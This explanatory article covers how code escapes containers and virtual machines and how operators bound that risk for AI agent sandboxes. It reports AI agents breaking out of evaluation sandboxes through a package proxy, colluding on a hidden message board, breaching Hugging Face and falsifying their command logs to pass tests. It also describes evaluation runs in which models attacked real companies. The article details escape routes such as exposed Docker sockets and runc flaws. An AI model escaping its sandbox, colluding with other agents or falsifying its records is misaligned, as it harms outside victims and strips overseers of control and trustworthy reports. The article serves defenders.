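# Sandbox escape: how code breaks out of containers and virtual machines, and how the remaining risk is bounded

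## What separates untrusted code from the host machine?

A sandbox is an environment that confines a program's effects within a boundary set in advance. Web browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, cloud companies run their customers' programs in them, and developers of AI agents (language models that act by calling tools and running code) usually run the agent's code in them too. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox, and the guest is the program or system inside it. A sandbox escape happens when guest code reads, writes or runs something outside the boundary.

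Sandboxes are software and have bugs, so all of them carry some risk of escape. The size of that risk depends largely on which code separates the guest from the host. On Linux, which most servers run, the main designs are the container, the virtual machine and the userspace kernel. All three rely on the processor's separation of privilege levels.

### User mode and kernel mode

A processor runs code in one of at least two modes. In kernel mode, also called supervisor mode, code may use every instruction, including the privileged ones that drive devices or change the page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical addresses. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in this mode and controls memory, devices and processes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they cannot use privileged instructions. If a program tries one anyway, the processor switches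 to kernel mode instead of executing it, and the kernel can then terminate the program, as the xv6 guide's *User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls* explains.

Neither the modes nor the page tables would be useful without the other. *User mode I* (2026), a set of University of San Francisco lecture notes, explains that without page tables a program could read the kernel's data with an ordinary load instruction, and that without modes it could install its own page table, "which is the same as owning the machine".

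So a program can calculate by itself, but for a file, a network connection or a new process it has to ask the kernel. The request is a system call. Take a program that has already opened a file and now wants to read from it:

1. The program puts the number of the call and its arguments into the processor's registers. For a read the arguments are a file descriptor (the number the kernel gave out when it opened the file), the address of a buffer, and a count of bytes. Linux numbers its calls, and read is number 0.
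2. The program executes a special instruction. The processor switches to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel fixed beforehand, and from there, as James Madison University teaches it, control reaches the kernel function sys_read().
3. The kernel checks the arguments and finds the data, either in memory or by sending a request to the disk driver.
4. The kernel copies the bytes into the buffer and returns to user mode.

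In steps 2 to 4, the most privileged code on the machine works on arguments that the program chose. If that code fails to check a length or mishandles a race between two threads, the program may be able to use the mistake to take control of the kernel. According to lecture notes from MIT, any kernel bug may be a security exploit. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, counts about 400 system calls and treats each as a possible route of attack. Linux also doesn't isolate parts of the kernel from one another, according to MIT's *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), so a bug in a rarely used part can be as useful to an attacker as one in the memory manager.

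### What a container consists of

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host kernel restricts and gives a private view of the system. The restrictions come from several kernel features, which developers added at different times for different purposes.

**Namespaces** give a container its private view of the system. Programs identify files by path, processes by number, and network services by port, and a namespace changes what those identifiers refer to. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, covering mount points, process numbers, networking, user and group IDs, inter-process messages, the host name, some clocks, and the root of the control group tree. A process in its own process namespace cannot stop a program on the host because it has no number for that program. A user namespace can map root inside the container to an ordinary user outside. Docker, the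 best-known container software, supports this mapping but leaves it off by default.

**Control groups** limit how much memory, processor time and disk or network traffic a group of processes can use, which keeps one container from starving the rest. According to Docker, they do not protect one container's data from another.

**Capabilities** are parts of root's power that a Linux administrator can grant separately. In traditional Unix, a process either ran as root and bypassed every permission check, or had none of root's privileges. Docker starts a container with a short list of capabilities, so root in the container cannot load code into the kernel or mount a disk. But one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Granting it to a container restores much of root's power.

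**Seccomp filters** restrict which system calls a process can make. A filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each call. It takes the call's number and arguments as input, and its output determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Some are blocked because they give access to things that have no namespace, such as the kernel's key store and the system's time and date. Others are blocked because people have used them to break out of containers.

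A system call filter can stop a program from opening any files, but it can't tell a password file from a scratch file. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. The kernel's developers chose this design because a program could otherwise change the path after the filter checked it but before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

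**Mandatory access control** can make that distinction. An administrator writes a policy on what each program may access, and the policy applies even where ordinary file permissions would allow more. AppArmor and SELinux are the most common examples, and both use the Linux Security Module framework, which the kernel documentation describes in *Linux Security Module Usage*. Smalley, Fraser and Vance explain in *Linux Security Modules* that the framework calls a hook function at critical points in the kernel, such as access to a file, and the security module behind the hook allows or denies the operation. The framework adds no protection without a module and a policy.

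When a program inside a container opens and reads a file, the kernel runs the seccomp filter on both calls, looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, compares the process's user ID and capabilities with the file's permissions, and checks the AppArmor or SELinux policy. It counts the memory and disk traffic toward the container's control group. Then it runs the same filesystem code that it would run for any program on the host.

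All of those checks are code in the host kernel, which the container shares with everything else on the machine. An attacker who takes control of the kernel through a permitted call can rewrite the records the checks depend on. The developers of gVisor, a rival design from Google, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a product to promote, but Docker also lists incomplete isolation, alone or in combination with kernel vulnerabilities, among the primary risks of running containers. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compares two commercial services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had been running its customers' short functions in containers inside virtual machines, with one customer per virtual machine, while Microsoft's Azure put several customers' containers on one kernel. A kernel bug could therefore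 expose customers to each other on Azure but not on AWS.

### The same read in a virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the guest its own kernel. Intel and AMD processors support this by adding a second division to the one between user and kernel mode. The host runs in root mode and the guest in non-root mode, and each has its own user mode and kernel mode. The guest kernel can handle system calls and change its page tables without involving the host. A second set of tables confines the guest to its own memory by translating the guest's physical addresses into real ones. These tables map only the memory that belongs to that guest, and the guest cannot read or change them.

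Virtual machines also rely on two pieces of host software. The hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) is a host process that sets up each machine and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. QEMU is a long-established example.

Inside the virtual machine, the program makes the same read call, but the guest kernel handles it. If the data are already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel finds which disk blocks hold the data and sends a request to the disk device. That device exists only in software, so the processor leaves the guest (a "VM exit"), KVM takes over, and the request reaches the VMM. The VMM stores the guest's disk as a file on the host. It makes its own read call to the host kernel for the right part of that file and places the result in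 the guest's memory.

Much less crosses the boundary of a virtual machine than that of a container. A program in a container can exercise all of the host kernel's filesystem code, which handles directories, links, renames and files of every length. A guest instead uses a disk device, which MIT describes as having numbered 4-kilobyte blocks that the guest reads or writes whole. An attacker who becomes root in the guest or takes over its kernel can send malformed requests to the virtual devices, but still needs a bug in KVM, the VMM or the processor to escape.

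A VMM can be a large program, though. MIT puts QEMU at 1.4 million lines of C, a language in which a buffer mistake can easily let an attacker in. MicroVMs use a smaller VMM. Firecracker, which AWS built for its functions service, has about 50,000 lines of Rust, whose compiler rules out most such mistakes, and it emulates only a few devices. A companion program, the jailer, sets up namespaces and control groups and drops its own privileges before launching Firecracker, which runs under a seccomp filter. These features, also used for containers, confine the VMM in case the guest breaks into it.

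### The same read in gVisor

gVisor gives the guest a separate kernel without giving it a separate machine. Its main component, the Sentry, is a userspace kernel: an ordinary host process that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, another memory-safe language. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in a table it keeps and returns it, and no call goes to the host.

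Reading a file does require the host. gVisor intercepts the program's call, by default with seccomp (used here to catch calls rather than refuse them) and optionally with KVM. The Sentry then finds the file in its own records. It normally isn't allowed to open host files, so the Gofer, a second process with slightly more privilege, has already opened the file and passed it the descriptor. The Sentry uses its own arguments to make a read call to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* compares this to a VMM reading from its disk file, because in both designs the guest can cause a host call but cannot dictate its arguments. The Sentry also runs under a strict system call filter, in its own namespaces and with minimal capabilities.

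The gVisor developers claim that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, to break out. The argument is good for attacks through ordinary system calls. It is incomplete, though, because intercepting those calls relies on host kernel code, the Gofer has rights that the Sentry lacks, and an attacker inside the Sentry can already use any files the Sentry has open.

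The table gives the code on which each boundary rests. "Either" means that an attacker has to defeat both.

| Design | Kernel that answers the program | Code that must be free of exploitable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | All host kernel code behind the permitted calls, including the restrictions themselves; the software that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine (KVM and QEMU) | The guest's own | KVM; QEMU, with its virtual devices |
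| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The guest's own | KVM; either the VMM or the jail around it |
| Userspace kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry | The host's interception code; the Gofer; either the Sentry or the host code behind its few permitted calls |

All four also depend on the processor, and none offers much protection against its flaws. Among the stronger designs, a virtual machine has to boot a kernel and reserve memory, and gVisor adds work to every system call and lacks any Linux feature that nobody has rewritten for it. Because of these drawbacks, people still use plain containers for code they would prefer to isolate more strongly.

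### How defenders describe vulnerabilities and risk

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier made of a year and a serial number, and a single entry is also called a CVE. Vendor notices for CVEs usually follow the form of AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), which describes a flaw in Firecracker's jailer that let a user overwrite host files under certain circumstances. The notice lists the affected versions, the fixed versions, and a workaround for people who cannot upgrade, which is to restrict the jailer's folder to trusted users. AWS had already restricted that folder on its own services, so the flaw did not affect them. Whether a CVE matters on a particular host often depends on preconditions such as who can access this folder.

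A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, so patching cannot protect against it. The defender may not know it exists.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to help, and how much an exploit would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not measure how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw.

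Defence in depth means using several defences so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. gVisor (2019) compares it to a castle with redundant walls, narrow entrances and a moat. A container's restrictions share a weakness because one kernel enforces them all, so a single kernel bug could defeat several at once. They still help by keeping the attacker away from some of the kernel's bugs. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen defences are in place, and none of the designs above reduces it to zero.

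### Why agent-generated code is a different problem from a server

Someone attacking a web server must first get code running on it, typically through a flaw in the service or a stolen password. Much of ordinary server security (firewalls, logins, checks on input) is meant to prevent this. A sandbox for an AI agent is designed to run whatever program the agent writes, so if the agent is misbehaving, or somebody has planted instructions in a document it read, a hostile program can run inside the sandbox without having to break in first.

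Running untrusted code changes which vulnerabilities are urgent. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network take over a machine without an account typically scores 9.8. A kernel flaw with the same consequences typically scores 7.8 if the attacker must already be running code on the machine, because the need for local access lowers the score. Code in an agent sandbox already has that access, but an operator who patches in order of score will still leave the kernel flaw for later.

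Cloud companies have dealt with untrusted code for years because they run arbitrary programs for customers they don't know, and Firecracker and gVisor are both used for this. A server operator who knows in advance which program will run has an easier task. As Anjali and colleagues note, most programs use only a fraction of the system calls, so the operator can block the rest with a seccomp filter and treat an attempt to use one as a possible sign of compromise. An agent's system calls are harder to predict, since it may compile a database and later debug a network tool. gVisor's developers argue that a filter loose enough for most workloads has to leave most of the kernel exposed. If they are right, seccomp is weakest for the varied programs that an agent sandbox has to run.

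## Whom must the sandbox hold, and what else could let them out?

Nobody can say whether a container is strong enough without knowing what will run in it and what an escape would cost. A threat model sets those facts down in writing. For a sandbox it has five parts:

- **What the sandbox protects.** The host's files and passwords are the obvious entries. The list should also include other guests, services on the internal network, and outsiders on the internet whom the code could attack.
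- **Who controls the code.** With an agent this is rarely one person. The user sets the task and the model writes the program, but the authors of every document and software package the agent reads can influence it too.
- **What they can do.** This covers their skill (can they find a zero-day, or only run published exploits?), their privileges inside the guest, and whatever the guest can reach without escaping, such as mounted folders and network services.
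- **How many attempts they get.** A student running one notebook and a laboratory running tens of thousands of agents face very different odds with the same software.
- **Who shares the host.** An escape onto an empty machine is a nuisance. An escape onto a machine full of other people's data may be a disaster.

The chance of an escape grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 attempts, that is about 63%. Real attempts are usually not independent, which tends to make things worse. An exploit that works once will probably work on every host with the same software, so the first success helps everyone who learns of it.

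### Four sources of hostile code

An agent can do damage by mistake, without trying to escape. It might delete the wrong folder, fill the disk, or run a test suite against a live database because the password was available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs agents in sandboxes to test them for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* described accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern at the time. Since an agent won't exploit a kernel race condition by accident, a plain container is enough for most such mistakes, as long as it has nothing valuable inside.

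An attacker can also plant text for an agent to read in a web page, a bug report or a package's documentation. They never touch the sandbox directly, but can plant the same text in many places and wait. They may not need to escape, because what they want is often already inside. *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, a survey on the personal site wal.sh, describes agent code as running without review and with real credentials while an attacker steers it. Such code can send a password out over a permitted connection, however strong the boundary between the sandbox and the host.

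A malicious user chooses exactly what code runs and has time to prepare. KVM, Firecracker and gVisor are all open source, so the user can install the same version on their own machine and develop an exploit there. Limiting the number of attempts on the real service does little to stop them, because they may need only one.

The last source is a capable model that pursues a goal of its own. It could have the malicious user's skill, and it is present in every sandbox where the operator runs it, so shutting down one run does not remove it from the next. In 2025 AISI treated this as a future problem and said it was researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. In July 2026 models did attack their sandboxes, though apparently only to pass the tests they were taking.

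Skill matters more than motive when choosing a sandbox boundary, because a boundary that contains a malicious expert will also contain an equally skilled model, whatever its motive. Motive matters more for monitoring, because an agent that makes a mistake leaves accurate records, while an attacker may falsify them.

### Grading tooling, host and network separately

AISI released its toolkit in August 2025 as a set of plugins for Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. Inspect stays outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the result, so the model doesn't have to be inside either. AISI acknowledges that a smaller risk remains, because a sandboxed agent might one day attack Inspect's own code through the results it sends back. The plugins cover Docker containers, clusters managed by Kubernetes (software that runs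 containers across many machines), and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

AISI's accompanying protocol classifies isolation on three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet. Separating the axes is useful because a sandbox can be strong on one and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection has strong host isolation but no network isolation. A model that can only use a calculator needs little of either.

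Labels such as T0.H2.N2 appear to give a letter and a grade for each axis. AISI's announcement names the axes but does not define the numbers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which compares five products, uses T0.H2.N2 for a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own infrastructure, and who trusts the infrastructure but does not fully trust the code. This interpretation is the paper's own and does not settle whether, for example, H2 requires a virtual machine, so anyone who finds the label in a product's documentation should ask for a description of the set-up.

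### One operator or many customers

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's threat model excludes attacks by one customer on another, leaks through shared parts of the processor, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live use of unpublished vulnerabilities. A single operator can set aside the first three much more easily than a service with many customers can.

An operator who runs only their own jobs can keep the host nearly empty, wipe it between jobs, and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. If something escapes, the data at risk on that host are the operator's own. A service that places several customers on one host puts an attacker next to other customers' data, and the attacker can buy as many attempts as they can afford. Some attempts don't require an escape, because one guest may be able to infer another's secrets from the timing of a processor cache they share. The management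 software also becomes a target, since it can start, stop and inspect every customer's sandboxes. Staff are slower to switch off a suspicious host because doing so interrupts innocent customers.

Even a single operator can have something like tenants when running many agents in parallel. The operator relies on the agents not to help each other, but they may be able to do so through the services they share.

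### Exits that need no kernel or hypervisor bug

Some escapes exploit configuration errors. In AISI's tests, models frequently escaped through exposed Docker control sockets and containers with excessive privileges. Other escapes go through the network, and even a narrow connection can reveal a lot. In another experiment, AISI limited the network access of an agent called OpenClaw to internal proxies for language models and asked it to find out about its surroundings. It identified the organisation and the operator's full name, mapped part of the cloud infrastructure, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. The organisation's name appeared in network settings and in the certificates that identify servers. An attacker would want this kind of information before attempting an escape, though the agent's discoveries were not themselves an escape.

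The most serious known case went through a service that the sandbox was supposed to use.

### The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working exploit. The agents had no direct internet access, but many jobs needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore let the agents reach a package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, which had internet access and kept copies of packages it downloaded from public sites.

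According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them by server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to request an address the caller chooses. That attempt failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded. Agents also began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. They needed no vulnerability for this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that allowed it.

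On June 26, agents found a worse flaw. When Artifactory renewed an access token, it failed to reject an invalid signature, so a caller with a basic login could obtain administrator rights. A monitoring tool flagged related scanning the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff said the run did not have to stop. Artifactory went down on July 4, apparently from the volume of agent activity, and responders discovered the administrator-level compromise only then. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

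The rebuilt Artifactory had been online for less than 48 hours when agents reached the internet through it again, just after midnight UTC on July 8. They used a different flaw, which was also unknown until then. The rest went quickly:

| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board inside Artifactory |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
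| 11 | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face production server |
| 12 | Agents have administrator-level access across several Hugging Face clusters, less than 13 hours after those first commands |
| 13 | The intrusion ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
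| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents had inferred that it might hold material related to their tests. They executed code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had first reached the internet on July 8, eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

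At OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another's package downloads, and any agent with permission to install a package could also leave a message.

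The agents pooled their results, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments the group could learn from. A threat model that counted 1,200 separate weak attempts would therefore have been badly wrong.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers and wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The counts from Wijk and colleagues are probably more reliable than their interpretation of motives. They spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they call those tools often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get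 a passing grade. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that group accounts for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making the command shown differ from the command that had run. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but either way a defender should collect logs from somewhere the guest cannot write to.

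### Why a permitted service widens the sandbox

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that a sandbox gains the reach of any service that the code inside can take over. Operators who list permitted destinations usually ask what data could leave through each one, which the paper considers the wrong test. Artifactory could contact the whole internet, so an agent that controlled Artifactory could too. GitLab, which sells software for automated build jobs, points out that those jobs have the same structure as an agent sandbox.

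Most of the ways to secure a package proxy take little effort. A client that only downloads packages never needs the proxy's administration or token-renewal routes, so the operator can block them. The proxy should be able to connect only to the package registries it serves. Its normal traffic is repetitive, so unusual requests should stand out. If untrusted code can reach an internal service, the operator should secure that service as though it were exposed to the internet.

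Removing the proxy would be simpler still. An operator who knows a task's dependencies in advance can install them before the agent starts. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was entirely unnecessary, though that may be too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI says some of its workloads needed packages. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment. JFrog has also been patching Artifactory, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight CVEs.

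### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

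The models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Claude was looking for a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. In four runs the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another run Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run a model scanned around 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

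Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and attributes the incidents mainly to operational failure. It based this on its own reading of its transcripts, and was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published. The models responded in different ways after finding signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, and Claude Mythos 5 concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but an operator can't rely on a model to do that.

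Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong. An attempt to open a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before any agent started would have found the fault immediately. Anthropic lists this kind of validation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

### What stronger host isolation would have changed

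Stronger host isolation would not have stopped either company's models from reaching the internet. In Anthropic's case the path was already open, so a microVM with the same network settings would have carried the same traffic.

In OpenAI's case, some agents did break through a host boundary. On July 9, two of them separately became root on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Root access wasn't enough to get the second agent onto the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt, and it got out only by exploiting Artifactory. Other agents had exploited Artifactory to get out the day before and, as far as OpenAI reports, didn't need to break through a host boundary first.

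Host isolation mattered more on July 19, in a separate series of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Agents that could already run code inside an Artifactory container used a published Linux kernel vulnerability to become root on the machine beneath it, then gained administrator rights over the cluster. A patched kernel or a virtual machine around Artifactory would have hindered the escape from the container, but a better sandbox around the agents would not have, because they were already working inside the proxy.

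OpenAI afterwards required a microVM for every workload in this research environment and at first blocked all outbound connections from them. Blocking the connections closes the exit the agents used. The microVMs are still useful, because an attacker who can't use the network has more reason to look for a flaw in the kernel.

### A worked threat model for a coding agent

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that copies a customer's repository into a sandbox, installs its dependencies, runs its tests and proposes a change. The company runs 10,000 jobs a day and wants to run several customers' jobs on each host. Its threat model excludes dishonest employees and physical access to the machines. It also accepts that a sandbox can't protect a repository from code running in the same job.

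Existing systems meet parts of what such a service needs. In Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations, a trusted process outside the agent's environment makes all the calls to the model, and even that process holds a short-lived token instead of the provider's key. METR also prevents a task from granting itself internet access, and granting a task internet access doesn't give it access to anything inside the cluster. The University of Cambridge's guide to Docker's microVM sandboxes for coding agents describes a similar division on a developer's machine. The agent sees its project and a private copy of the Docker service, while the login token for the model stays on the host.

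The right-hand column of the table gives conditions against which the company can check a proposed design.

| Part of the threat model | This service | The design passes if |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Other customers' code and secrets; the company's credentials and hosts; outsiders on the internet | The sandbox contains no credential that works beyond the current job |
| Who controls the code | The customer, the authors of dependencies and of any text the agent reads, and the model | It holds when all of them are hostile, and nothing in the repository can loosen its settings |
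| What they can do | Act as root in the guest, use published exploits, and perhaps find a zero-day | No single flaw in a kernel, VMM or proxy exposes another customer's data |
| Attempts | 10,000 jobs a day, with new accounts easy to open | The company has set a tolerable number of escapes per year and can stop all jobs of one kind at once |
| Who shares the host | Other customers | No two customers share a kernel, and the company has either dealt with leaks through the processor or given each customer a separate host |
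| Permitted services | A package proxy, the customer's code host, and the model | Each could safely face the internet, the proxy connects only to its registries, and jobs cannot leave messages for one another |
| Configuration | Staff or suppliers will make mistakes | An automatic test tries forbidden connections from inside the sandbox before jobs start |
| Records | The agent may falsify anything it can write to | The company collects its logs outside the guest |

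The row on attempts is the most demanding. If the company will tolerate one escape in ten years, its escape rate must be below about one in 36 million jobs. Testing could not establish a rate that low, so the table also includes the requirement that no single flaw be enough to allow an escape.

If the service replaced its containers with a separate microVM for each job, customers would no longer share a kernel, but the change would not help meet the conditions on credentials, permitted services and configuration.

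## How does code escape from a container, and what closes each way out?

Code can escape from a container because the operator gave it control of something on the host, the software that creates containers has a flaw, or the host's kernel has a flaw that the code can reach. The easiest escapes need no flaw. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) collected 18 known escapes in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, and experts estimated how long each would take a security professional. Escapes through privileged containers, writable host folders and an exposed Docker service were among those estimated to take under half an hour, and large AI models manage most of these. Escapes that exploit flaws in the kernel or the container software were generally estimated to take longer.

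### Settings that hand over the host

A container run in Docker's privileged mode has every capability and can use the host's devices, and Docker applies neither its seccomp filter nor its AppArmor profile. Root in such a container can open the host's disk and change anything on it, or load code into the kernel. The kernel allows this because root there has the required capabilities.

People turn on privileged mode to get rid of permission errors, for example when running Docker inside a container. A product can also turn it on for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, which runs AI-generated code in containers, hardcodes privileged mode in the component that starts its sandboxes. They checked seven hardening measures, and an operator could not add five of them without changing Daytona's source code. Privileged mode alone ruled out four of the five, including seccomp and AppArmor.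 They also probed 14 kernel features that past exploits had used, and code in a Daytona sandbox could reach 11 of them.

If a Docker socket is exposed to a well-confined container, a program inside can use it to start a second container that isn't confined. The Docker service runs as root and accepts commands through this socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages. Anyone who can open it can start a container with any settings, including privileged mode and access to the host's whole filesystem. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because a program can still send messages through it. Docker can also accept commands over a network, which carries the same risk. Marchand and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the evaluation host, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

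A mount makes a host folder appear inside a container. The files in it are the host's own, and by default root in a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, so it can write to them with root's rights. If the folder holds anything that the host later runs or relies on, such as a startup script, a scheduled job or a list of login keys, code in the container can get its own program to run on the host. A narrower mount is safer but can still let code out, because a developer who shares only a project folder with an agent and then runs the project's build script outside the sandbox runs whatever the agent put in the script.

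An operator can fix all three without waiting for a patch. They can grant a program only the device or capability it needs, give an agent that builds container images a private Docker service inside a virtual machine, and share only an empty working folder. Kubernetes can prevent a container from starting if its settings break these rules, which is more reliable than asking every developer to remember them.

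These rules only cover the settings that somebody thought to list. They also depend on Docker enforcing its own settings, which it doesn't always do. According to Docker, a crafted build request could switch off seccomp and AppArmor for a build container even though the user had not allowed it, until version 29.6.1 fixed this in June 2026. Docker's *release notes* for 24 November 2026 describe a flaw that let a process inside a running container make a read-only mount writable while someone copied files into the container. The copied files could then change the host folder behind the mount.

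### Mistakes by the program that starts containers

Docker uses a smaller program called runc to create containers. Runc normally needs root privileges on the host to set up namespaces and mounts. It uses those privileges on a filesystem from the container's image, which an attacker may have written. It then drops its privileges and starts the container's program.

Attackers can exploit runc before it gives up its privileges. If runc checks a path and an attacker replaces the file there with a symbolic link before runc uses it, runc will perform a privileged operation on the file the link points to. Programmers call this a race between check and use. Other mistakes are simpler, but most of the serious runc escapes involve a privileged program handling something that the container can influence.

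CVE-2019-5736 is an early example. When runc entered a container, code running as root inside could overwrite runc's program file on the host. The next person to use runc on the host would then run the attacker's code as root. The developers fixed this by making runc run from a protected copy of itself.

TuxCare's *[CLSA-2025:1763648873] runc* (2025) describes CVE-2024-21626 as a file descriptor leak. runc failed to close a handle to a host directory before starting the container's program. An image could name that handle as its working directory, and its program would then start in the host's filesystem instead of the container's. The fixed version closes such handles and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

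In November 2025 the runc maintainers disclosed three more escapes in an advisory that Aleksa Sarai of SUSE posted on Openwall (2025). All three involve /proc, a directory of virtual files through which the kernel reports its state and accepts settings. Some of these settings have no namespace and apply to the whole host. One specifies the program that the kernel runs, with full privileges and outside any container, when a process crashes, so code in a container that can change this setting can escape by having the kernel run a program of its choice.

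To prevent this, runc mounts the container's null device (a file that discards anything written to it) over the sensitive files. In CVE-2025-31133, runc did not check that the null device was genuine, so an attacker who had replaced it with a link could make runc mount a sensitive file as writable. CVE-2025-52565 is nearly the same mistake with the container's console.

When runc starts a container, it writes a label that selects the container's AppArmor or SELinux policy. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect that write to a file where it had no effect, so the policy never applied, or to a file where it did harm. An attacker could therefore use this flaw to disable a defence that would have helped against CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565.

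| Defence | CVE-2025-31133 (null device) | CVE-2025-52565 (console) | CVE-2025-52881 (redirected writes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace that excludes the host's root | Stops it | Stops it | The advisory recommends rootless containers instead |
| Running as an ordinary user in the container | Stops it | Stops it | Not among the advisory's defences |
| Docker's default AppArmor profile | Stops it, unless the attacker also has CVE-2025-52881 | Does not help | Does not help |
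| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Should stop it, unless the attacker also has CVE-2025-52881 | Does not stop the full attack |

In a rootless container, runc runs as an ordinary user. Its writes can still be redirected, but it lacks the privileges that made this dangerous. According to the advisory, those missing privileges should block most of the redirected writes.

To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker has to influence how the container's mounts are set up. Code that is already inside a running container and cannot start another one can't do this. But CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) notes, as the advisory does, that a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image, can set up custom mounts. A coding agent may well write Dockerfiles, and a service that builds them on a shared host gives the agent the influence over mounts that these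 exploits require.

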